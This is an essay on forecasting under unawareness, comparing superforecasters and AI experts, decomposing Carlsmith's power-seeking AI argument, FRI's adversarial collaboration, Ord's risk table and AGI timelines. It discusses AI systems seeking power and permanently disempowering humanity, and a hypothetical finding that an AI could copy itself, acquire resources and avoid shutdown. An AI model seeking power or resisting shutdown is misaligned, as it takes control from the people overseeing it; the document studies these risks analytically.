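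Larsen's critics accept that the benchmark results count against superforecasters, but disagree with him about how much. They suggest starting from the superforecasters' view and moving towards that of the more accurate specialists, moving further the more the new question resembles the ones those specialists got right. Someone who predicted MATH scores well has earned some trust about next year's mathematics benchmarks, but it is much less clear that she can predict whether a parliament will ban a product. Larsen grants that benchmarks may not reflect AI's effects on the world, but he doubts that superforecasters would have predicted AI companies' revenue any better. He knows of no systematic forecasts that would settle the question.

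Both sides could agree that a grandmaster is better than a superforecaster at choosing a chess move, and that a superforecaster may be better than an expert at predicting an election. They disagree about where AI falls between these two cases. The resolved questions suggest that the answer depends on which part of AI is being forecast. The experts were better at forecasting the speed of technical progress, but they gave every result in the table a probability below 50% and would have been poor guides on their own. A sensible forecaster would rely on the technical trend more than either group did. She could still consult superforecasters on how institutions will respond, but FRI's results on AI provide little evidence that they are better at this than anyone else.

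The evidence on long-term danger is even weaker. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 short-term questions and their estimates of risks over the rest of the century, so the more accurate forecasters did not tend to give noticeably higher or lower estimates than the others.

The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. Several would test the claim about breadth better than a mathematics contest, because they depend on how people use AI as well as what it can do. They include the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. If superforecasters do clearly better than AI experts on those, Larsen's argument will apply mainly to technical questions. But employment and economic output have many causes besides AI and usually change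 slowly, so superforecasters could also do well by expecting little change.

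## What do unlisted possibilities do to forecasts of transformative AI?

Forecasters can extend long records of employment and economic output to 2030, but no such record exists for an AI catastrophe, so they often divide the question into steps and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) does this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.

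Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same six premises. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave their final probabilities in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

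| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
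| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had never claimed much precision for it. When he tried low and high values for the premises, his estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

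The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. Their probabilities for those premises multiplied to 42%, and his to 21%. For the last three, the products were 0.5% and 25%. So they expected dangerous systems but also expected people to contain them. Carlsmith considers the last premise largely an ethical question, and he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on ethics. If they had agreed with his 95% for that premise, their product for the last three would still have been only 0.5%.

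When asked for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave 1%, which is five times the product of their medians. The question covered only those six premises, so the difference isn't evidence that the forecasters allowed for routes the premises leave out. Taking medians before multiplying can produce such a gap. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 10% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%. Each premise has a median of 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, which have a median of 9%.

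### Routes outside the premises

Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound, since AI systems could take power without all six premises being true. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, despite little incentive to do so, or release one by accident. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such scenarios, though he says the adjustment is especially unprincipled. A route that nobody has thought of would add to the 5% in the same way.

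If the listed route has probability p and the unlisted routes together have probability q, and they are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

| Listed route | With 1% from unlisted routes | With 10% from unlisted routes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

Adding one percentage point for unlisted routes hardly changes Carlsmith's estimate, but it makes the superforecasters' product six times as large. A forecaster who reports a very low probability for a catastrophe is therefore also claiming that the routes she hasn't thought of are very unlikely. She may be right, but she can't support that claim by examining the listed route more closely.

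The routes are probably not independent, since all of them become more likely if AI advances quickly. If the listed route has a probability of 5% and the unlisted routes together have 10%, the total is between 10% and 15%. It is 10% if the listed route leads to catastrophe only when an unlisted one would too, and 15% if they never coincide. The choice of q affects the total far more than the correlation does.

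Good Judgment's forecasters also gave a 6% chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming it arrived by 2070. This question is broader because it doesn't require the six premises, which leaves room for other routes to catastrophe, but it also allows an extra 130 years. Nobody can tell from the answers how much of the difference between the two forecasts is due to the other routes and how much to the extra time.

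### Safeguards outside the premises

People can also fail to think of what would prevent a catastrophe. Carlsmith expects that harmful failures by AI systems would lead to product recalls, new laws, changes in safety standards and perhaps international bans, and he allows for these responses in his probabilities. He also suspects that in 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear-armed countries, and more use of nuclear weapons, than the world had seen by 2021. A forecaster in 1950 could have described the bomb quite well and still missed much of what would restrain governments from using it.

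Let s be the chance of an unlisted safeguard that would stop the catastrophe whichever way it started. The total then becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)) × (1 − s)

If p is 5% and q is 1%, an s of 16% brings the answer back to the forecaster's original 5%, and any larger s takes it lower. If q is 10%, s has to be about 66% to do the same. The forecaster can know that she has missed things without knowing which of these cases she is in.

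The fact that an estimate of 5% can rise by 95 points but fall by only five is no reason to expect surprises to raise it on average. Estimates for all improbable events have more room to rise than to fall. Someone who gives a one-in-a-million chance to a meteorite hitting her house tomorrow has no reason to raise her estimate just because nearly the whole scale lies above it.

Carlsmith mentions a doubt that lowers his estimate. His argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he expects such visions of the future to be wrong in general, often for reasons that nobody discussing them had considered. Even if such a vision is wrong, something else might go wrong instead. But he says he would feel much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false.

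### Counting the steps to safety

Some reviewers think that Carlsmith's division into steps biases the answer. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to framing the question as how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares similarly argues that survival requires many things to go right, and he put the chance of catastrophe above 77%.

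Listing the conditions for catastrophe can give a very different forecast from listing the conditions for safety, even when none of the individual probabilities looks extreme. If catastrophe requires six things and each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, its probability is about 5%. If safety requires five things, each with an 80% chance, and any failure causes catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. Carlsmith checked his result by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this is a weak test because he was already used to his earlier answer.

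How a forecaster breaks down the question also affects which way an omission distorts the forecast. A forecaster who lists the requirements for safety, or the routes to disaster, and forgets one will be too optimistic. If the list is instead of obstacles an AI system would have to overcome, forgetting one will make the forecast too pessimistic. In Carlsmith's argument, a forgotten obstacle would mean that one of his existing probabilities was too high, perhaps the 40% for his fifth premise. No step would be missing, because that premise already ends with humanity disempowered.

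### Why sceptics and concerned experts stayed apart

Some evidence on why such estimates differ comes from the FRI project in which 22 people discussed AI risk for two months without converging. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, explains how FRI chose the participants. In the 2022 tournament, the 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and had explained their reasoning well. For the "concerned" group, FRI recruited 11 people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

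In April and May 2023 the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. FRI defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100.

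| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' and concerned participants' final medians differ by a factor of about 167, though the highest sceptic's estimate and the lowest concerned participant's estimate were almost equal by the end. At the start, the sceptics' estimates differed from one another by a factor of as much as 30 million.

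For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute collected about 250 ideas for events before 2030 that could bring AI-risk sceptics and concerned participants closer together. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The time horizon explained more of the disagreement, because the sceptics also thought serious harm quite likely but expected it much later. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within 1,000 years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

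Selection explains a good part of the gap's size, because FRI chose people whose estimates it expected to differ by at least a factor of ten. In the 2022 tournament, which didn't choose people for their views on AI, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. FRI also recruited the concerned participants largely through personal recommendations. Carlsmith likewise says that most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it.

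Different starting points help explain why the gap lasted. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Suppose one person puts the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 1,000 and another at 1 to 4, and both agree that a new argument should double the odds. The first moves from about 0.1% to 0.2% and the second from 20% to 33%. The gap between them grows from about 20 to about 33 percentage points, even though they agree on how much the argument should change the odds.

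There is less evidence that either side was unaware of what the other knew. Participants could summarise one another's arguments well, and Carlsmith thinks much of his disagreement with superforecasters is about how to weigh considerations that both have in mind. But a reader of FRI's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which the concerned group had put first in its own account.

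Some participants found gaps in their own lists. One person in the concerned group went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had not really been part of the original estimate. All six people in that group who changed their forecasts lowered them, and three gave policy responses as the reason, as GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to react. In these cases, awareness growth, or at least closer attention to a safeguard, made people less worried.

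Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation for the earlier tournament: people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result can't embarrass them for decades. They report as evidence that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The first finding could also arise without this bias, because someone who expects a quiet decade followed by a sudden takeover would give the same pattern of forecasts.

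People who list the same possibilities could still give forecasts that differ by two orders of magnitude, so a gap that large doesn't measure unawareness. The same is true of the disagreements that DiGiovanni cites.

### Ord's entry for unforeseen risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. His list of causes includes a probability for "unforeseen" human-made risks. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) reproduces and questions the figures.

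| Cause | Chance over the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as permanent tyranny or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |

The catch-all is as large as the entry for engineered pandemics and 33 times as large as the one for nuclear war. *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes that the "unforeseen" and "other" entries make up most of the total risk that doesn't come from AI or engineered pandemics.

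Toby Ord has a good argument about natural dangers that covers even those nobody has discovered. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he points out that our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of ending it in each century, our chance of surviving this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. At one in 2,000 per century, it would be 37%. So the natural risk is probably not much higher than one in 2,000 per century, whether it comes from asteroids, volcanoes or something astronomers have yet to find.

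This argument can't support the one in 30 estimate, because people have had the power to destroy themselves for less than a century. For human-made risks, the evidence is the list of known dangers. Ord says that people found many of them only in the last hundred years, and he sees no particular sign that the discoveries are running out. He suggests plotting them by date to check.

Such a plot would help a forecaster estimate from past discoveries how many new dangerous technologies to expect, but not how likely each is to cause a catastrophe. If the next hundred years bring ten, the total risk is about one in 30 if each has a one-in-300 chance of causing a catastrophe, but only one in 300 if each has a one-in-3,000 chance. Past cases provide very little evidence about which figure to use, because none of the known human-made dangers has ended civilisation yet.

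Ord says that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA finds this surprisingly precise for such a subject, and that precision seems hardest to defend for the catch-all. Still, an error of that size wouldn't overturn Ord's main conclusion. If we treat the entries as independent and leave out the smallest, raising the catch-all from one in 90 to one in 10 increases the total only from about 16% to 23%, mainly because AI already accounts for ten percentage points.

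It is also unclear what belongs in the catch-all. Ord's one in 10 for AI combines a 50% chance that something more intelligent than humanity is created this century with a 20% chance that people would then lose control of their future. MichaelA lists five kinds of AI disaster that this estimate might include, among them systems that seize power, obey a malicious owner or make nuclear war more likely. If AI destroyed civilisation in a way that nobody has imagined, one reader might count it under AI and another under unforeseen risks. Anyone who adds an allowance for unlisted routes to Ord's one in 10 could therefore be counting them twice.

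A catch-all is also difficult to revise. When Ord returned to the subject about four years later in *The Precipice Revisited*, he examined four named risks: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Readers can follow new evidence on each of these, but it is much harder to identify evidence that would show whether the unforeseen risks had grown or shrunk.

### When will AGI arrive?

FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the most recent medians from both groups, based on a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI strictly, as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the median arrival year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

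People can easily leave out that condition when they repeat the dates. An expert who holds both median views gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), so the year when her estimate passes 50% is later than 2050.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect something called general AI much sooner. At the end of July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". These forecasts came from different people and did not include FRI's condition, but the definitions also differ. FRI's definition requires success in every non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI could not yet do could delay the date for years after AI had taken over most office work.

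The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises gave an 80% chance that the powerful, planning systems he describes would exist by 2070, but only a 40% chance that AGI would. Carlsmith accepts that these answers are compatible because the two thresholds differ, but he doubts that the difference justifies so large a gap.

Unlisted possibilities affect these dates less than one might expect. AGI counts however people build it, so an unforeseen method would change the date without making the question meaningless. FRI also relies on the panel's later opinion, so the panelists can judge a kind of AI that none of them pictured in 2026. A forecaster can allow for new methods and obstacles by widening her range of dates in both directions.

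But a date for AGI is little help in predicting what happens next, because "AGI" is a coarse description. Such systems might cost a dollar an hour to run or be affordable only to a few governments, and they might wait for instructions or pursue their own plans. In FRI's 2023 project, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave 88%. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to have such large effects, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

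### Which AI forecasts are most exposed?

The table ranks five kinds of question by how much an unlisted possibility could change the answer, starting with the least exposed.

| Question | What a forecaster might not have thought of | What she can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's score on an existing benchmark | A new training method | A recent trend, and a score that must lie between 0% and 100% |
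| The year AGI arrives, under a fixed definition | New methods and new obstacles | Any method counts, but there are few comparable cases |
| AI's effect on output and jobs by 2040 | New products, industries and laws | Long statistical records, unless AI breaks the old pattern |
| The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Routes to it and safeguards against it | A clear definition, but no past cases |
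| The effect of an AI policy over centuries | All of the above, and what later people or machines will value | Almost nothing comparable |

Economic effects come third because, over longer periods, they depend on both when powerful AI arrives and how people use it. The order isn't strict, though. Forecasting next year's economic growth is safer than forecasting any date for AGI, because a year is usually too short for an unlisted invention to change a whole economy.

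The form of an economic question also matters, because a question about growth can be answered using a past average. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Like other base rates, that average includes the effects of inventions no forecaster in 1870 could have listed, such as cars, antibiotics and computers. But transformative AI would by definition break this pattern, so the average is least useful for forecasting it.

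Catastrophe ranks below economic effects because forecasters have no such average to start from, and because adding a small probability for unlisted routes to catastrophe can multiply a low estimate. The probabilities FRI's participants gave show how much a forecast depends on its starting point.

Estimates of a policy's long-run effect are the most exposed to unlisted possibilities because they depend on the difference between two such forecasts. Suppose a law would cut the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise, which concerns $1 trillion of damage, from 65% to 55%. If the other premises stay the same, the chance of catastrophe falls from 5.1% to 4.3%, or by 0.8 percentage points. That is less than the "percentage point or two" he would add for scenarios outside his premises. If the law doesn't affect those scenarios, it still reduces the risk by 0.8 points, however likely they are.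 But if it makes them one percentage point more likely, for instance by pushing AI development to places where nobody monitors it, the total risk rises slightly. The calculation also leaves out how the law would shape the centuries after 2070 if no catastrophe happens by then.

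## Can forecasters reduce what they are unaware of?

One participant in FRI's 2023 project lowered an estimate of AI risk after thinking harder about regulation. Forecasters can also use methods to look for such gaps deliberately, without waiting for a discussion to expose them. A method can help forecasters list more possibilities without making their forecasts more accurate, so each method needs evidence that it does both.

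### Premortems

In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a forecaster assumes that her forecast has already failed and explains why. Suppose she gives a 90% chance that a parliament will pass a budget by the end of June. She imagines that it is July and there is no budget. In looking for a cause, she may think of a court ruling or a minister's resignation that she hadn't considered. If her forecast had been 10%, she would imagine that the budget had passed.

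The exercise gives her causes but no probabilities. Five vivid reasons for failure might push her from 90% down to 60% when together they justify a drop of only a few points. She could also make the opposite mistake and treat a premortem that produces nothing as a sign that her list is complete, much as people did in one of the experiments on missing causes.

Superforecasters' red teams do a similar job, but nobody can tell from a team's score how much its red team contributed. A proper test would randomly assign some forecasters to do a premortem and others to spend the same time on ordinary research, then compare the two groups' Brier scores.

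### Scenario exercises

In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote a set of scenarios that ranged from producers restricting supply to growth continuing as usual. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption in these scenarios. In a typical scenario workshop today, a small group of experts picks the two most uncertain factors and combines them into four stories. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether these workshops counter tunnel vision.

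One program builds scenarios automatically from a description of the actors, their goals, and the events that can happen. One test started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 combinations. The program found eight combinations that the countries could reach in at most five events. Five of the pairs were at war in at least one of those eight. Over the next five years, three wars broke out among the six countries, each between one of those five pairs.

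Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would have had only a 2% chance of including all three wars. But a well-informed reader could have picked the most hostile pairs, and the designers published the program after the wars had started, so hindsight may have influenced its rules.

A second test covered shipping routes. Its scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. The scenarios had only three outcomes: a closed route, diverted ships, or both. "A closed route" is coarse enough to cover both a ship stuck for six days and a war that lasts for years.

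Such a program can work through combinations that workshop participants don't have time to consider, but a person must first describe the kinds of event it combines. It also treats all its scenarios as equally plausible, so it produces no probabilities to score.

### Pooling lists

People with different backgrounds may think of outcomes that the others miss, and the overlap between their lists suggests roughly how many they have all missed. Suppose an economist lists 20 ways a currency union could break up, and a historian working alone lists 15. If ten entries appear on both lists, the historian found half of the economist's entries. She may therefore have found about half of all the possible ways, which puts the total near 30. Their combined list has 25, so about five are missing. If only three entries matched, the same reasoning would give a total of 100, with 68 missing.

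Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. It assumes that the two lists are independent and that every possibility is equally easy to think of. If two people read the same newspapers, their lists will overlap too much, and the method will underestimate how many possibilities are missing. A possibility that neither person could conceive of doesn't affect the overlap.

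A forecaster can also take a colleague's list of conditions and fill in her own probabilities, as *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests. If the result differs from her original forecast, she may have found a condition she left out, or just an inconsistency in her estimates.

### Conditional trees

FRI has tried to collect experts' ideas more systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe interviews with 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each participant first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. Staff turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do any of several things to a country's people, such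 as preventing at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

FRI then asked eight superforecasters how likely some of these events were and how learning whether each one happened would change their estimate of extinction. A question scores highly if learning its answer should move the forecast a lot on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 2%. If an event has a 50% chance, and she would move to 3% if it happened and 1% if it didn't, she expects to move by one percentage point. If an event has a 0.1% chance and would move her to 50%, she expects to move by only about 0.1 points, because it almost certainly won't happen.

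Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The comparison slightly favors the interviews because the websites weren't trying to find informative questions. Even the best question from the interviews scored only 6.3% of the maximum possible. The ratings depend on how well the superforecasters understand AI, so the superforecasters could badly underrate a warning sign if none of them grasped its importance. In 2030, FRI can start checking whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to.

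The interviews added to the list. A staff member compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with questions already on the websites. Two were mostly or fully covered, 12 partly covered, and 17 mostly or wholly new. Many experts also said that the interview led them to ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. We don't yet know whether the method makes forecasts more accurate, and it takes a lot of work.

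### Writing questions and answering them

*Superforecasters aren't real*, a post on the forecasting site Manifold, argues that superforecasters are experts only at answering questions, and that thinking of the right questions is a different skill, which takes creativity and knowledge of the subject. An investor who wants to know the political risk of owning shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, could learn from an oracle that a Chinese invasion by 2028 has a 14% chance and a full blockade 8%. She would still have to think of asking whether China might block only the materials TSMC needs, or assassinate its scientists.

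It offers no test of this, and a reader objected that the two skills can't be separated so neatly. Superforecasters do write questions for themselves whenever they split a large question into smaller ones. An experiment with AI forecasters suggests this helps. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions, research them, and use the results in its forecasts. The system's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 on the 0-to-1 scale.

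The gain is small and could be due to chance. The system also researched the subquestions two days after the main questions, so it may have seen more recent news. The improvement came entirely from better calibration, while the system became slightly worse at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The better calibration could mean that the system found considerations it had missed, or only that more research made it less overconfident.

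### Have AI forecasters caught up?

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first verifiable demonstration of expert-level AI forecasting at scale. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses several AI agents that search the news separately and a supervising agent that looks up whatever they disagree about. It then moves the final probability away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. On ForecastBench, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, it was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than the market alone. Most of these tests used past questions, and the researchers found it surprisingly hard to keep later news out of the searches.

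By July 2026, FRI was reporting that several models had reached the same level on ForecastBench. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch objects on behalf of Good Judgment that the superforecasters' results there are two years old, and that newer models answer entirely different questions. Their scores aren't directly comparable because some questions are harder than others. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would average a Brier score of 0.09 on events with a 10% chance and 0.24 on events with a 40% chance. Statisticians can adjust for difficulty, but the ranking then depends on how well they estimate it. Hatch wants people and AI systems to answer the same questions at the same time with the same information, and says that no leading AI company has accepted his invitation.

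The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions, gives people and AI systems the same questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer Cup, that system was 40th, while two other AI systems were in the top ten. With so few questions, luck can affect the rankings a lot. Hatch would add that Metaculus's best forecasters haven't gone through Good Judgment's selection and don't work in its teams.

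The best AI systems are probably close to very good human forecasters on short-term questions, but nobody has shown that they are better. There is much less evidence of how well they do on more unusual questions. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten asked two systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He belongs to a movement that is working for such a treaty, and admits that he discounted the answers because the question was so unlike the ones forecasters practise on.

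### Does any test measure conceiving of new outcomes?

ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup score answers to questions that people have already written. An AI system could win either without thinking of an outcome that people had missed. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts that a much better forecaster would also be better at spotting unknown risks, such as a coronavirus pandemic that nobody had thought to ask about. This is plausible, but the post gives no evidence for it.

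One experiment suggests that a forecaster can have one of the two abilities without the other. In *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*, Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave language models the background to a news story and asked what would happen next. The models listed ten possibilities in each round, for up to 16 rounds. Another language model checked whether the list included what happened. The table shows how often it did for one of the two collections of news events.

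| Model | One round | 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model | 7.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model | 6.0% | 25.9% |
| The same Qwen model, after training that rewarded only closeness to the real outcome | 11.8% | 25.7% |
| The same Qwen model, after training that also rewarded variety | 8.6% | 30.3% |

Training that rewarded only closeness to the real outcome nearly doubled the Qwen model's success in a single round, but made no difference over 16 rounds because the model kept repeating itself. Training that also rewarded variety produced a less accurate first list but a better collection overall. Training AI systems only to predict the most likely outcome may therefore make them worse at finding unlikely ones.

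The experiment also gives some evidence that pooling helps. In 335 cases, GPT-4o-mini missed the outcome in all 16 rounds, and the untrained Qwen model found it in about a tenth of those cases. Some of that gain may come simply from having another 160 guesses.

Even the best model in the table missed about 70% of the outcomes. The models were small, and much larger ones might do far better. Many of the misses were probably ordinary events that a person would recognise at once, and a strict judge may have rejected some near matches. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much experts are unaware of, but researchers could use the same method to measure that.

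Language models can also write forecasting questions in bulk. In a study by Bosse and colleagues, AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, and kept 1,499. About 4% had flaws or missing data that made them impossible to settle, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The agents needed the articles because language models tend to repeat themselves when asked for ideas without source material. Most of the questions therefore follow from developments that somebody had already reported. The researchers checked the questions for clarity, difficulty and variety. They could test awareness by counting how many of the biggest surprises of late 2025 had a question beforehand.

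### Fixing the list in advance

Human forecasters could take a test like the one Chang and colleagues gave to language models. Each forecaster would list every outcome she can think of and give a probability to "something else". The organisers would lock the list and, once the outcome was known, have judges decide whether it was on the list. They would need to limit the number of entries and reject vague ones, since "tensions continue" would match almost anything.

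Suppose forecasters list the possible outcomes for 300 unrelated questions and give "something else" a 10% probability each time. If they are well calibrated, about 30 outcomes should fall outside their lists, and more than 40 would rarely do so by chance. If 60 do, they should have said 20%. Having a randomly chosen half of the forecasters do a premortem first would show whether it reduces the number of missed outcomes, and whether forecasters who still miss some give "something else" a more accurate probability. The organisers could also ask everyone to forecast a named event, to learn whether a longer list improves ordinary forecasts.

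This would measure how much probability forecasters set aside for outcomes they haven't thought of, in fields where researchers can collect hundreds of cases. It wouldn't show whether the same amount is right in a field where surprises are more common.

### Comparing fields

To deal with that problem, researchers could run the comparison DiGiovanni suggests, between fields where decisive new considerations are rare and fields where they are common. Historians would read policy reviews from 2000 to 2020 and count how often a consideration missing from earlier reviews reversed a mainstream recommendation. Without seeing any forecasts, they would then pick ten fields where this was rare and ten where it was common. Superforecasters would answer 50 questions per field about the following three years, and the researchers would compare their Brier scores with those from base rates alone. The figures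 in the table are invented.

| Average Brier score (0-to-1 scale) | Few reversals | Many reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Superforecasters, if the result favours Lewis | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Superforecasters, if the result favours DiGiovanni | 0.12 | 0.19 |

In the result that favours Lewis, superforecasters beat base rates by 40% in the stable fields and 35% in the others, so their judgment still helps when surprises are frequent. In the result that favours DiGiovanni, their advantage falls from 40% in the stable fields to 5% in the others. If the superforecasters' average advantage typically varies by 0.04 between similar fields, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 0.018, or nine percentage points of advantage. The study could easily detect a fall from 40% to 5%, but it couldn't distinguish a fall to 35% from no fall.

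The researchers would also have to match the fields on other features, such as data quality, because fields with many reversals may be hard to forecast for unrelated reasons. They could assign some superforecasters to do premortems or pool their lists, and see whether those methods slow the decline.

Even a result like the one in Lewis's row would cover only named events over three years. Anyone applying it to a world with superintelligence would have to assume that the trend continues in a field where reversals may come faster than in any of the 20.
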